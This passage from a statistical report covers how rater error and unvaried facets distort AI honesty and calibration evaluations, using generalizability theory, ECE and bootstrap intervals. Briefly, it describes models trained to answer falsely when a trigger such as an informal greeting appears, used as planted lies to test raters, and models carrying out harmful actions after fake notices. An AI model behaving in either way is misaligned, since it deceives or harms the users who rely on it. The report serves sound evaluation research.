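| 10–90% | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

At the judge's measured error rate, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how Zhu constructed the answers. A judge with 10% errors and one with 20% errors can have almost the same coefficient (0.451 and 0.457) if the second scores a more varied set of answers.

Zhu found a similar problem with Φ(λ), a version of the dependability coefficient for tests with a pass mark, λ. This coefficient is the average squared distance of the universe scores from the pass mark, divided by the average squared distance of the observed scores from it. It is easy to mistake for the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision because it lies between 0 and 1 and refers to a pass mark.

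| Claims needed to pass | Correct decisions by the judge | Φ(λ), judge's verdicts | Φ(λ), correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.608 | 0.673 |

The correct verdicts lead to the right decision every time, but their Φ(λ) is only 0.54 to 0.68 because Φ(λ) treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set. An answer that contains five of these ten might contain a different share of another ten. The judge has a higher Φ(λ) than the correct verdicts at the two lower pass marks because it credited answers with 0.46 claims too many on average, which moved the typical score further above those marks.

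Zhu recommends calculating every coefficient twice, once from the judge's labels and once from known-correct labels for the same responses. If the two values are close, the coefficient mostly describes the responses. The report should also give the spread of the correct scores and the judge's two error rates. As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist entries accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. These figures show which way the judge errs and which entries need rewriting, while a KR-20 of 0.52 shows neither.

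The test was easier than judging honesty because the claims appeared word for word in the answers. It also used only one judge, and the 180 answers covered just 13 of the questions. If the 30 answers without usable verdicts count as wrong decisions, accuracy at a pass mark of five falls from 92.8% to 79.5%. The main argument follows from the formulas, so none of this affects it.

When ranking models, researchers can avoid the ratio by reporting the error in the units of the scale. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses the minimum detectable difference between two models, which is about 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance). With a relative error variance of 0.0488, this difference is 0.61 points on the 0–4 scale. It is the same for the varied and similar groups of models because the formula does not include model variance.

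### Why six models barely determine a variance

An Eρ² of 0.67 would be very imprecise if it were estimated from only six models. In the example, the variance of the models' averages is 0.10 + 0.0488 = 0.1488, the sum of the model variance and the error variance. Suppose six models produced this variance. If the averages follow a normal distribution, multiplying the estimate by its five degrees of freedom and dividing by 12.83 and 0.83, the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution, gives a 95% interval for the true variance of 0.058 to 0.895. Subtracting the error variance leaves a model variance between 0.009 and 0.85, so Eρ² could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.95.

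Thirty models with the same estimate would narrow the range for Eρ² to between 0.48 and 0.82. Adding items would reduce the error but would not show how much models in general differ. In the data from *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the uncertainty about the variance between systems exceeded 100% of the estimate, while the minimum detectable difference was accurate to about ±7%. The minimum detectable difference depends only on error components, which that study could estimate from tens of thousands of degrees of freedom.

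With few models, the estimated model variance can easily be negative. If the true model variance is 0.02 and the error variance is 0.0488, the variance of six models' averages will be smaller than the error variance in about 38% of studies. Subtracting the error variance then gives a negative estimate even though the models differ.

Researchers handle negative variance estimates in different ways. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets them to zero before calculating its coefficients. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) estimates 31 effects, starting with the most complex interaction. It keeps negative values while solving for the simpler components and sets them to zero only for reporting. The second procedure is safer because an early zero would change every component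 calculated from it. Either way, replacing negative values with zero makes the estimates too high on average, because it raises the lowest underestimates and leaves the overestimates unchanged.

A reported zero is also weak evidence that a source of variance is unimportant. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the estimated variance between repeated responses to the same prompt was zero for Gemini and Claude on MT-Bench, a conversation test, because the calculation can return negative values, which are set to zero. The paper interprets the zeros to mean that this variation is negligible compared with the residual. That may be right, but a study with too few repetitions would produce the same zeros, and only an interval around the estimate can distinguish the two explanations.

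The problem is worse for raters, because studies often have only two. Song and colleagues used two human raters, which leaves one degree of freedom for differences in severity. A 95% interval for a variance with one degree of freedom runs from about a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. Interactions are easier to estimate. The same two raters scored 30 students, so the student × rater component has 29 degrees of freedom.

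Scoring many responses does not compensate for testing only a few wordings of the judge's instructions. Zhu simulated studies in which a judge scores 210 responses under each of three wordings. The true variance between wordings was 0.175, and the estimates of that variance had a standard deviation of 0.183. The dependability coefficient, Φ, averaged 0.865, but it ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 in the middle 90% of the simulated studies.

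Bayesian methods show how uncertain the variance estimates are. Before seeing the data, the analyst specifies a prior distribution of plausible values for each variance. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. If the prior excludes negative variances, the posterior does too. Hardy and Kim calculated their reliability coefficients from many draws from the posterior instead of from a single set of estimates. The spread of these results gives a credible interval for each coefficient.

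A prior can also rule out implausible variances. The upper limit of 0.85 for the six models corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.92 points on a 0–4 scale, and earlier tests may show that models rarely differ that much. The choice of prior strongly affects the estimate when there are few models, so a study of six models should repeat the analysis with a second reasonable prior and report both results. If the study makes claims only about those six models, it can skip the model variance and compare particular pairs.

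### One prompt, one team, one rubric

An interval cannot reveal the effect of a facet that never varied in the study, however much data the researchers collect.

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how large such a hidden effect can be. They sent five language models 196 false notices, such as fake payment requests, and recorded how often the models carried out the harmful action. In the standard procedure, they first asked the model how credible the notice was. When they left that question out, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average.

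| Model | Harmful actions, credibility question first | Harmful actions, no question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% |

Gemma-2-9B did worse than Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B with the question and better than both without it. A study that always asked the question would have attributed the whole difference to the models. This matters for honesty tests because they often need to ask a model what it believes. MASK asks in separate conversations, which keeps the question from influencing the answer the model gives under pressure.

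A fixed team of raters can hide just as much variance. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had annotators look for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Krippendorff's α ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches with the same task and guidelines, and the paper attributes most of the variation to who annotated each batch. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on 62% of items. In the next round, which included a new annotator, agreement fell to 39%. The new annotator found stigma in 67% of the items, and the two returning annotators found it in 30% and 25%. If the original team had annotated both rounds, its agreement rate would not have shown that another trained person might find stigma more than twice as often.

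The rubric is the facet that researchers vary least. Kanaan and colleagues had two annotators check the truth of 60 generated news items. With four categories, κ was 0.151, because the annotators often disagreed about whether an item was true or unverifiable. On the simpler question of whether the content was problematic, their κ was 1.0. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a classifier could predict language-model judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. Some criteria may be harder to meet, and the paper does not claim that the rubrics' wording caused the verdicts. But a study with a single rubric cannot investigate whether wording affects verdicts.

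The remedy is to vary each suspected facet in at least part of the study. A second team could score 100 of the responses, or the first team could score them again with an independently written rubric. Two conditions give a very imprecise variance estimate but are enough to expose an effect as large as the 15 points Kanaan and colleagues found. If varying the facet is impractical, the claim has to include the condition, for example "as judged by this team with this rubric". Researchers can also take the facet's variance from a similar study and calculate how far it would lower Eρ².

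### When both raters make the same mistake

Suppose a rater's score is the sum of the response's actual honesty, an error shared by all raters in the team, and the rater's individual error. Let these be uncorrelated, with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two raters' scores for the same response differ only in their individual errors, so the ICC is (0.5 + 0.3)/1.0 = 0.80. But a single score correlates with actual honesty at only √0.5 = 0.71. Adding raters averages out their individual errors and brings the reliability of the average score close to 1, but its correlation with actual honesty never exceeds √(0.5/0.8) = 0.79.

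In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found a shared error of this kind in their own labels. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version without its main subject. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became one about "this chief". Including other tasks on opinions and on how models treat different users, the study collected 5,620 responses. Two authors each scored about half of the responses, with an overlap of 600 that both scored. They agreed on the correctness of 92.5% of the 120 factual answers in that overlap (κ = 0.853).

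Under the rubric, a reply that only asked for the missing information counted as an abstention. Both raters scored 19 such replies, and both marked all 19 as wrong answers. These shared mistakes made up 17% of the 111 agreements counted in κ. A third person who only settled disagreements would not have found any of them.

Before the analysis, Sadi and colleagues reviewed, with help from an AI system, all 468 factual replies that contained clarification or refusal language, and changed 247 labels to "abstained". Those 247 replies and four that the models never finished are the only abstentions in the final data, so the raters had apparently never used the category. Counting how often each rater used each label would have revealed this before anyone calculated κ.

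The mistake mattered for the study's main result. After the audit, the models were wrong in 52% of the answers they attempted to incomplete questions and 39% of those to complete ones. If all 247 replies had stayed in the data as wrong answers, the figures would have been about 68% and 40%, more than doubling the gap. (The raters had marked a few of the replies correct, so the real effect was slightly smaller.)

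It had little effect on the ranking because all five models asked for clarification at similar rates, between 32% and 36%. In an honesty test, the rates might differ more. If one model asked for clarification on 30% of the items and another on 5%, and all raters called these replies lies, the first model would appear 25 percentage points less honest even if the two were otherwise the same. The raters would agree perfectly about these replies, and the false difference would raise both the model variance and Eρ².

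In the same study, agreement improved without new evidence that the labels were right. The two raters also classified the wording of each answer as hedged, qualified or assertive, with a κ of 0.498. They then re-read the definitions and scored the category again, as their plan allowed, and κ rose to 1.0 over 359 responses. The definitions gave examples of typical words for each level and made "qualified" the default for plain statements, so the task may have come close to looking for particular words. The second result shows that two people can apply the definitions identically, but not that other raters would do the same or that the three levels capture how uncertain an answer sounds to a user.

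In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective a set of texts was, then rated them again later. Their second ratings correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second ratings correlated with their own first ratings. They had apparently moved towards a common standard rather than just corrected occasional slips. Some of the improvement in agreement may also be due to the choice of texts, many of which the annotators had strongly disagreed on at first. For an honesty rubric, the first κ should therefore stay in the report, and new raters should test the clarified definitions on responses that nobody has scored.

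### Checking labels when belief is hidden

Sadi and colleagues could correct their labels because anyone can see whether a reply only asks a question. A lie is harder to verify, since the model's belief does not appear in the reply. Asad and colleagues therefore showed their annotators the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning omits the model's motive, all the annotators lack the same evidence and may make the same mistake.

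Asad and colleagues point out that agreement between judges does not establish accuracy, because no true deception label exists for their responses. Two of the models they used to check their judge agreed more with each other (κ = 0.80) than either did with the judge. Those two models may have been more accurate than the judge, or they may both have applied a stricter standard for deception.

One remedy is to mix in replies known to be dishonest, which researchers can write themselves or get from models that others have trained to give false answers. Asad and colleagues used published models that answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the prompt contains an irrelevant trigger, such as an informal greeting. They kept the six of twelve model-trigger combinations that had at least 90% accuracy without the trigger and at most 60% with it. This gave them 877 answers known to be false, each with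 an answer to the same question without the trigger for comparison.

If raters do not know which replies are planted, the share of planted lies they catch estimates their sensitivity, and the share of planted honest replies they flag estimates their false-alarm rate. These estimates are imprecise without a fair number of cases, since catching 45 of 50 planted lies is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 96%. Planted lies may also be easier to recognise than spontaneous ones, which would make the raters look better than they are. A false answer is also not necessarily a lie, as some of the trained models reported high belief in their triggered answers.

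Audits can cover the ordinary responses, but they need to include a random sample of the labels that raters agreed on, because reviewing only disagreements misses every shared error. If an independent reader finds no mistakes in 100 randomly sampled agreed labels, the true error rate among them is probably below 3%. In their audit, Sadi and colleagues instead searched for one suspected type of mistake by its wording. Such a search would not find misleading half-truths, which have no typical vocabulary.

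Raters should also be able to say that the evidence is insufficient. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) suggests including an option for cases that cannot be annotated and having the same person label some items twice. If each rater is consistent over time but raters differ from one another, they probably hold different views of what counts as deception. If individual raters change their own labels, the rubric or the response is more likely to be ambiguous.

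Separate rater pools can expose errors that come from training. Two groups learn the rubric from different instructors, do not discuss cases with each other, and score the same responses. If κ is 0.85 within each group but 0.50 between them, much of the agreement within a group comes from its own conventions. In the variance analysis, the pool becomes a facet with raters nested in it, and the response × pool component measures how differently the groups judge particular responses. The comparison misses mistakes that both groups make, so a half-truth that deceives everyone will be detected only if it is among the planted cases or an auditor has better evidence than the raters.

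## How does rater error distort a verdict on calibration?

A calibration study may need human raters for two tasks. If a model answers "I believe it was 1853" without giving a percentage, someone has to rate how confident that sounds, either with a number or with a coarse label such as "hedged", "qualified" or "assertive", as in *Wrong with Confidence*. If the answers are free text, someone also has to mark each one right or wrong. Errors in either task, even completely random ones, can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

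### From single answers to a calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the share of answers that are right against how confident the answers are. For a perfectly calibrated model the curve is the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve in one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 26 are right (65%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

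AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.59 in this example, and chance is 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of the confidence that models state before and after reasoning, reports both ECE and AUROC because confidence can match accuracy on average without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always sounds 70% sure has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

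Neither statistic exists for a single answer, so there is no score per response to put into a variance decomposition. Calculating an ECE for each rater and averaging the results doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, but one rater rates every answer as 10 percentage points more confident than it is and another rates every answer as 10 points less confident. Each rater's scores give an ECE of 0.10, so the average is also 0.10. If the study first averages the two ratings of each answer, the ECE is zero. ECE uses the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the raters' opposite errors cancel only if the study averages their ratings before calculating it.

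### Random rating errors look like overconfidence

Let C be the confidence that an answer conveys to readers on average, and let one rater's score be R = C + e, where e is a random error. The reliability of the ratings, λ, is the variance of C divided by the variance of R. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, so that answers with C = 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

A study that groups answers by R instead of C will find something else. If the rater's error carries no information about whether the answer is right, accuracy among answers rated r equals the average C of those answers. The slope of the line that predicts C from R is their covariance divided by the variance of R. Because e is unrelated to C, that covariance is just the variance of C, so the slope is λ. With μ as the average confidence,

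accuracy at rating r = μ + λ(r − μ)

If μ is 0.70 and λ is 0.60, answers rated 0.95 are right 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 85% of the time. The model looks ten points overconfident there because the top ratings include many answers that the rater scored too high. At a rating of 0.45, which is equally far below μ, it looks ten points underconfident.

Averaging k raters with independent errors raises the reliability to kλ/[1 + (k − 1)λ] (the Spearman–Brown formula). With three raters, the reliability is 1.8/2.2 = 0.82, and the gap at 0.95 shrinks to about 4.5 points.

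| Rated confidence | Accuracy, no rating error | Accuracy, one rater (λ = 0.60) | Accuracy, average of three (λ = 0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 45% | 55% | 49.5% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 85% | 90.5% |

If C and the errors are roughly normal and C has a standard deviation of 0.12, one rater's scores give this perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.05, however many answers the study collects. Averaging three raters' scores reduces the ECE to about 0.02. AUROC would be 0.66 without rating error, but it is 0.62 with one rater and 0.65 with three.

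The relevant λ is the reliability of the score used in the analysis. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues, for human annotations in general, that a study using averaged ratings should report the reliability of the average, not of a single rater. If different people rate different answers, their differences in severity act as noise and lower λ, but if one person rates everything, that person's severity shifts the whole curve sideways.

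The derivation makes three assumptions. First, errors average zero at every level of confidence. This cannot be quite true at the ends of the scale, because nobody can rate an answer above 1. Second, the relationship between C and R is linear, which is exact for normal distributions and approximate for many others. Third, errors are unrelated to correctness. A rater who knows the right answer might rate a wrong answer as less confident than it is, which would make the model's confidence look more informative than it is.

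Psychologists met the same problem in studies of people's judgments of their own confidence, some of which found underconfidence and others overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that adding random error to well-calibrated judgments can produce both patterns, depending on whether researchers group the judgments by true or stated probability. Harvey (1997) objected that this account seems to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain.

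The two meanings are easier to separate for AI systems, because the error is in the user's reading of the answer. Although the model in the example is not overconfident, a user with the same random error as the raters will find that the answers they read as 95% sure are right only 85% of the time. The uncorrected curve therefore shows how far individual users can trust their own impression of the model's confidence, but it should not be used to judge the model's choice of words.

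Pooling easy and hard questions can instead make the curve steeper. In *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, Budescu and Johnson (2011) reanalysed a study in which 45 people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball from 12 spots. The curve for all distances combined was notably steeper than the curve for any single distance. In a second experiment, after they adjusted for distance and differences between throwers, stated confidence no longer clearly predicted which shots went in.

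Budescu and Johnson recommend a logistic mixed model with terms for such influences. In an AI study, this would separate knowing which questions are hard from knowing which answers are wrong. The model does not correct the shrinkage caused by rating errors, because it still treats each confidence score as exact.

### A tendency that all raters share

Suppose every rater thinks hedges express less doubt than the intended audience would, and so scores each answer's confidence 0.10 too high. If the system is well calibrated for that audience, answers rated 0.80 will be right 70% of the time, and adding raters won't reduce the ten-point gap. A shift of about this size may be realistic, since people in the study by Asad and colleagues rated answers about one point out of ten more confident than the models' own reports of commitment.

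Whether the shift is an error depends on the claim. If the claim is that these readers will trust the model too much, how they interpret hedges is part of what the study is meant to measure. If the claim is about readers in another country or profession, or about the model's internal uncertainty, the shift is a bias. A second pool of raters from that country or profession can reveal the bias in a claim about readers there, but not in a claim about the model's internal uncertainty.

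Internal uncertainty is harder because a model's hedges do not have a fixed meaning. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated the internal confidence behind a phrase by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the original. They took the average for each phrase as its meaning, for 13 models and 11 datasets. The average was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. A fixed table that translates "probably" into a percentage would therefore be wrong by different amounts for the same model on different tasks.

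### Errors in marking answers right or wrong

Suppose a marker accepts a share Se of the right answers and rejects a share Sp of the wrong ones, regardless of how confident they sound. If the true accuracy in a bin is a, the marked accuracy is

(1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)a

Marking errors flatten the curve again, by a factor of Se + Sp − 1, where Se and Sp are the marker's sensitivity and specificity. If both are 95%, the factor is 0.90, and a bin with a true accuracy of 95% shows 90.5%. If the confidence ratings also come from one noisy rater, answers rated 0.95 are right 85% of the time but the marker scores only 81.5% of them as right, so a perfectly calibrated model appears 13.5 points overconfident.

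These errors are easier to reduce than errors in confidence ratings. If three markers err independently, a majority vote is wrong on only about 0.7% of answers, and the marked accuracy in the 95% bin is 94.3%. The vote does not help if an assured tone persuades all three that a wrong answer is right. That would hide overconfidence by counting confident wrong answers as correct. Researchers can reduce this risk by having one group mark answers with the hedges removed and another rate the tone without knowing the right answer.

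Evaluators also need a rule for scoring refusals. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) excludes them from ECE but counts them as zero confidence in AUROC, so a rater who mistakes a refusal for a wrong answer changes both statistics.

### How consistently do people hear a hedge?

Tao and colleagues also built the largest dataset discussed here that could be used to measure noise in confidence ratings. Four language models wrote answers to 200 factual questions at five intended levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Crowd workers rated 10,000 of these sentences for confidence from 0 to 100, with five ratings each and instructions to ignore whether the answer was correct.

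Many workers did not follow the instructions, for example by giving 100 to a refusal that should have received 0. Tao and colleagues identified workers who consistently scored refusals as 0 and used their ratings to calculate a mean and standard deviation for each intended level. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that mean. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and 1,622 sentences with the three ratings needed for inclusion.

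The screening removed sincere disagreement as well as careless work. It would have discarded about a third of the ratings even if every worker had been careful and the ratings were normally distributed. A model-written sentence that people interpreted quite differently from its intended meaning would tend to drop out altogether. The remaining ratings agree largely because of how the researchers selected them, so a λ calculated from them would be too high. They also cover the scale unevenly, with 988 sentences at the moderate level and only 64 at the high level, where overconfidence matters most.

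Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an average poorly summarizes how people interpret a hedge. For "I believe the answer is apple", they consider both 30% and 70% reasonable ratings. If ratings of most answers varied that much, a single rater's λ could easily be below 0.60.

They then trained a small language model to predict the ratings from the text. Its typical error on the screened sentences was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly. Such a predictor works like one fixed rater. If its rating of "as far as I know" is wrong, it makes a similar error on every answer with that phrase, and repeating the scoring does not reduce the error.

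Rating error could explain some differences but is too small to explain others. With this predictor, Claude Sonnet 4's ECE on the SimpleQA benchmark fell from 0.54 to 0.20 when the prompt asked it to hedge if uncertain. GPT-5's fell from 0.471 to 0.467, and reading a few phrases slightly differently could reverse that change.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the screened sentences to test whether language models can replace the human raters. Three small models scored each sentence three times, and their scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.85 with the human averages (Pearson correlation 0.845). This is encouraging, but the test favoured the models because their prompt included example hedges with average human ratings from the same dataset, and because it used only sentences that had survived the screening. The correlation would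 also be the same if the models scored every sentence too high or too low by the same amount, and such a shift could make an ECE based on their scores badly wrong.

Yeh and colleagues represent an answer's confidence as a distribution over readers rather than a single number. This distinguishes an answer that every reader takes as 50% sure from one that half take as 30% and half as 70%. In their experiments, though, the spread comes from the three language models, and the correlations test only the averages. Nobody yet knows whether the models disagree about the same sentences that people do.

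### When is it safe to correct for unreliability?

Researchers who know λ can correct the observed slope by dividing it by λ. In the example, 0.60/0.60 = 1, which correctly shows that the model is calibrated. If they had estimated λ as 0.45, the corrected slope would be 1.33 and the model would look underconfident. With an estimate of 0.75, the corrected slope would be 0.80 and the model would still look overconfident.

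Spearman's 1904 correction does the same for a correlation between two noisy measures by dividing the observed correlation by √(λ₁λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the measures' reliabilities. If the human averages in Yeh and colleagues' comparison had a reliability of 0.80 and the models' scores had a reliability of 0.95, the corrected Pearson correlation would be 0.97. If the human reliability were 0.70, it would be 1.04, which is impossible for a correlation.

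Spearman's formula can fail badly when an estimated reliability is close to zero. In the study that found the prompt-dependent ranking reversals, Li and Ni correlated two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network to learn, separately for each of 100 types of image. They averaged each measure over two training runs, and some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. The formula gave correlations beyond ±1 for 70 of the 100 types, the largest about 24,000. Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error remains infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate runs, because an estimated reliability can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

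One rule for correcting a correlation for unreliability is to test first whether each reliability is clearly above zero, using an F-test at the 10% level. If either test fails, researchers report the uncorrected correlation and state that they did not correct it. If both pass, they correct it using the upper confidence limits of the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule led to no correction 87% of the time and was about as accurate as never correcting. With 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

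In a calibration study, the units would be answers and the repeated measurements would be raters. The correction assumes that no rater shifts the scores of all the answers at once. A strict rater who scores every answer breaks this assumption, so the analysis has to remove differences in severity first. Using an upper limit for λ makes the correction cautious, but it can leave a calibrated model looking somewhat overconfident. If the true λ is 0.60 and the limit is 0.70, the model's corrected slope is 0.86 rather than 1.

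### Intervals that include the raters

ECE is biased upward even without rater error, because chance deviations in either direction count as positive gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers in ten equal bins, with accuracy around 70%, the accuracy in each bin of 20 will miss its expected value by about 8 points on average, so the ECE will be about 0.08. With 2,000 answers, it will be about 0.03. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a squared version of the measure, that this bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

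Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, remove most of the bias from the squared version. For each answer, they take the difference between correctness (1 or 0) and confidence. Squaring the average difference in a bin multiplies each answer's difference by itself as well as by the others. The products of a difference with itself are never negative, so they push the estimate up. The researchers therefore use only products of differences from two different answers. They also derive an interval that can include zero, and find that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error is small.

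Their interval doesn't account for error in the confidence scores. With enough answers, it would exclude zero for the perfectly calibrated model with λ = 0.60, because the rated confidence is miscalibrated. The usual bootstrap, which repeatedly draws test items with replacement and recalculates the statistic, has a similar limit. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that it reflects only variation in the test data and assumes the system is fixed.

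*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) resamples items and raters together. Adding the model's repeated samples gives the following procedure:

1. Draw items with replacement, as many as the study has.
2. For each drawn item, draw with replacement from the model's stored responses.
3. Draw raters with replacement, once for the whole dataset, and average their ratings of each response.
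4. Sort the responses into bins again and recalculate ECE and AUROC, along with any correction for λ.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

If two models are being compared, each round should use the same drawn items and raters for both, so that shared item difficulty and rater severity cancel out. If each response has its own raters, step 3 instead draws from that response's ratings.

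Accounting for uncertainty about the raters can make a confidence interval much wider. Suppose three people rate all the answers to 500 items, and their severities have a standard deviation of 0.10, the same share of the scale as in L2-Bench. Item sampling alone gives a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points for average confidence minus accuracy. Adding the uncertainty about the raters widens it to about ±12.

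Resampling gives only approximate variances for crossed data. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, developed the method of resampling rows and columns separately for large crossed tables. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed factors, and describes Owen's as slightly overestimating it in most cases.

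With three raters, the errors can go the other way. The bootstrap underestimates the variance due to severity by a third on average. Most draws also include the same person twice, which makes the averaged ratings noisier than the real ones. In the example with λ = 0.82, the reliability within a draw would average about 0.73, and the apparent gap at 0.95 would grow from 4.5 to almost 7 points. The resampled ECEs therefore tend to be higher than the ECE from the actual data. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that its bootstrap intervals for a smoothed calibration error need not contain the estimate itself. With so few raters, a study can instead recalculate the difference between two models with each rater left out in turn. This shows whether the verdict depends on how one person interprets hedges, though it does not produce an interval.

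## How many raters, items, prompts and samples are needed?

Researchers can run a small pilot to find out which errors are large, then use the results to work out how many raters, items, prompts and samples the main study needs. They first need to decide what the main study's result should apply to, because that determines which differences count as error.

### Pressure stays fixed, paraphrases vary

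Suppose evaluators want to know which models are more honest with customers when the truth could cost the company a sale. The models are the object of measurement. Items, wordings, samples and raters are random facets, because the ranking should hold for other sales scenarios, other ways of asking and other trained raters.

The pressure to lie is part of the question, so it is a fixed facet with a separate result for each level. If every scenario has a mild and a strong version, each version needs its own ratings. Each also needs its own variance components, because models that almost never lie under mild pressure can't differ much at that level.

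Paraphrases of a prompt are a random facet only if they put the same pressure on the AI system as the original. Someone who won't rate the answers can compare each paraphrase with the original and reject any that adds a deadline, a threat or a hint about the answer the user hopes for.

The items have to cover the range of scenarios that the claim is about. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, warns that test makers can raise reliability by making every task a slight modification of the others, but that this lowers validity. Twenty-five variants of the used-car scenario might produce a very reliable ranking of the models, but only for honesty about used cars.

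### Running a crossed pilot

In the pilot, several raters independently score the same responses. One workable design has six models, six items, four wordings and two samples per prompt, which makes 288 responses. If three raters score all of them, the pilot produces 864 ratings. At three minutes per rating, each rater works for about 14 hours.

That is almost as many ratings as a main study with ten models and 100 ratings per model. Researchers can save a third of the work by having only one of the three people score the second samples. They can also count the pilot scores towards the main results if the prompts and rubric stay the same. Even so, a pilot of this size makes more sense for a benchmark that will be reused than for a single comparison of two models.

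How ratings are divided among items, wordings and raters matters as much as their total number. With six models and four wordings, the estimate of the model × wording variance has 5 × 3 = 15 degrees of freedom. Using twelve items in two wordings takes as many ratings as six items in four, but leaves only five degrees of freedom. AgreeStat's *ICC under the Mixed Factorial Design* reports that using more than five raters improves the precision of an inter-rater coefficient only marginally when the number of ratings per rater is fixed.

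The researchers then fit a mixed model with a term for each component they want to separate. The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends judging an extra term by whether it changes the conclusion as well as whether it improves the fit. Researchers can leave out a statistically significant interaction if it doesn't change the ranking or its reliability, but one that lowers the reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 belongs in the model.

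### Three ways to spend the ratings

Suppose the pilot gave the variance components from the earlier invented example. The first two designs below each use 100 ratings per model. The third repeats the first with a second sample for every prompt, which doubles the ratings to 200.

| | 50 items, 1 wording, 2 raters per response | 25 items, 4 wordings, 4 raters sharing the work | First design with 2 samples |
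|---|---|---|---|
| Model × item | 0.15/50 = 0.0030 | 0.15/25 = 0.0060 | 0.15/50 = 0.0030 |
| Model × wording | 0.03/1 = 0.0300 | 0.03/4 = 0.0075 | 0.03/1 = 0.0300 |
| Model × rater | 0.02/2 = 0.0100 | 0.02/4 = 0.0050 | 0.02/2 = 0.0100 |
| Sample | 0.20/50 = 0.0040 | 0.20/100 = 0.0020 | 0.20/100 = 0.0020 |
| Residual | 0.18/100 = 0.0018 | 0.18/100 = 0.0018 | 0.18/200 = 0.0009 |
| **Relative error** | **0.0488** | **0.0223** | **0.0459** |
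| Item | 0.20/50 = 0.0040 | 0.20/25 = 0.0080 | 0.20/50 = 0.0040 |
| Wording | 0.01/1 = 0.0100 | 0.01/4 = 0.0025 | 0.01/1 = 0.0100 |
| Rater | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 |
| Item × rater | 0.06/100 = 0.0006 | 0.06/100 = 0.0006 | 0.06/100 = 0.0006 |
| **Absolute error** | **0.0884** | **0.0459** | **0.0855** |
| Eρ² | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Φ | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Using four wordings instead of one reduces the relative error by 0.0225, and using four raters instead of two reduces it by another 0.0050. Halving the number of items adds back only 0.0030. Together, these changes reduce the smallest difference between two models that the study can reliably detect from 0.61 to 0.41 points on the 0–4 scale.

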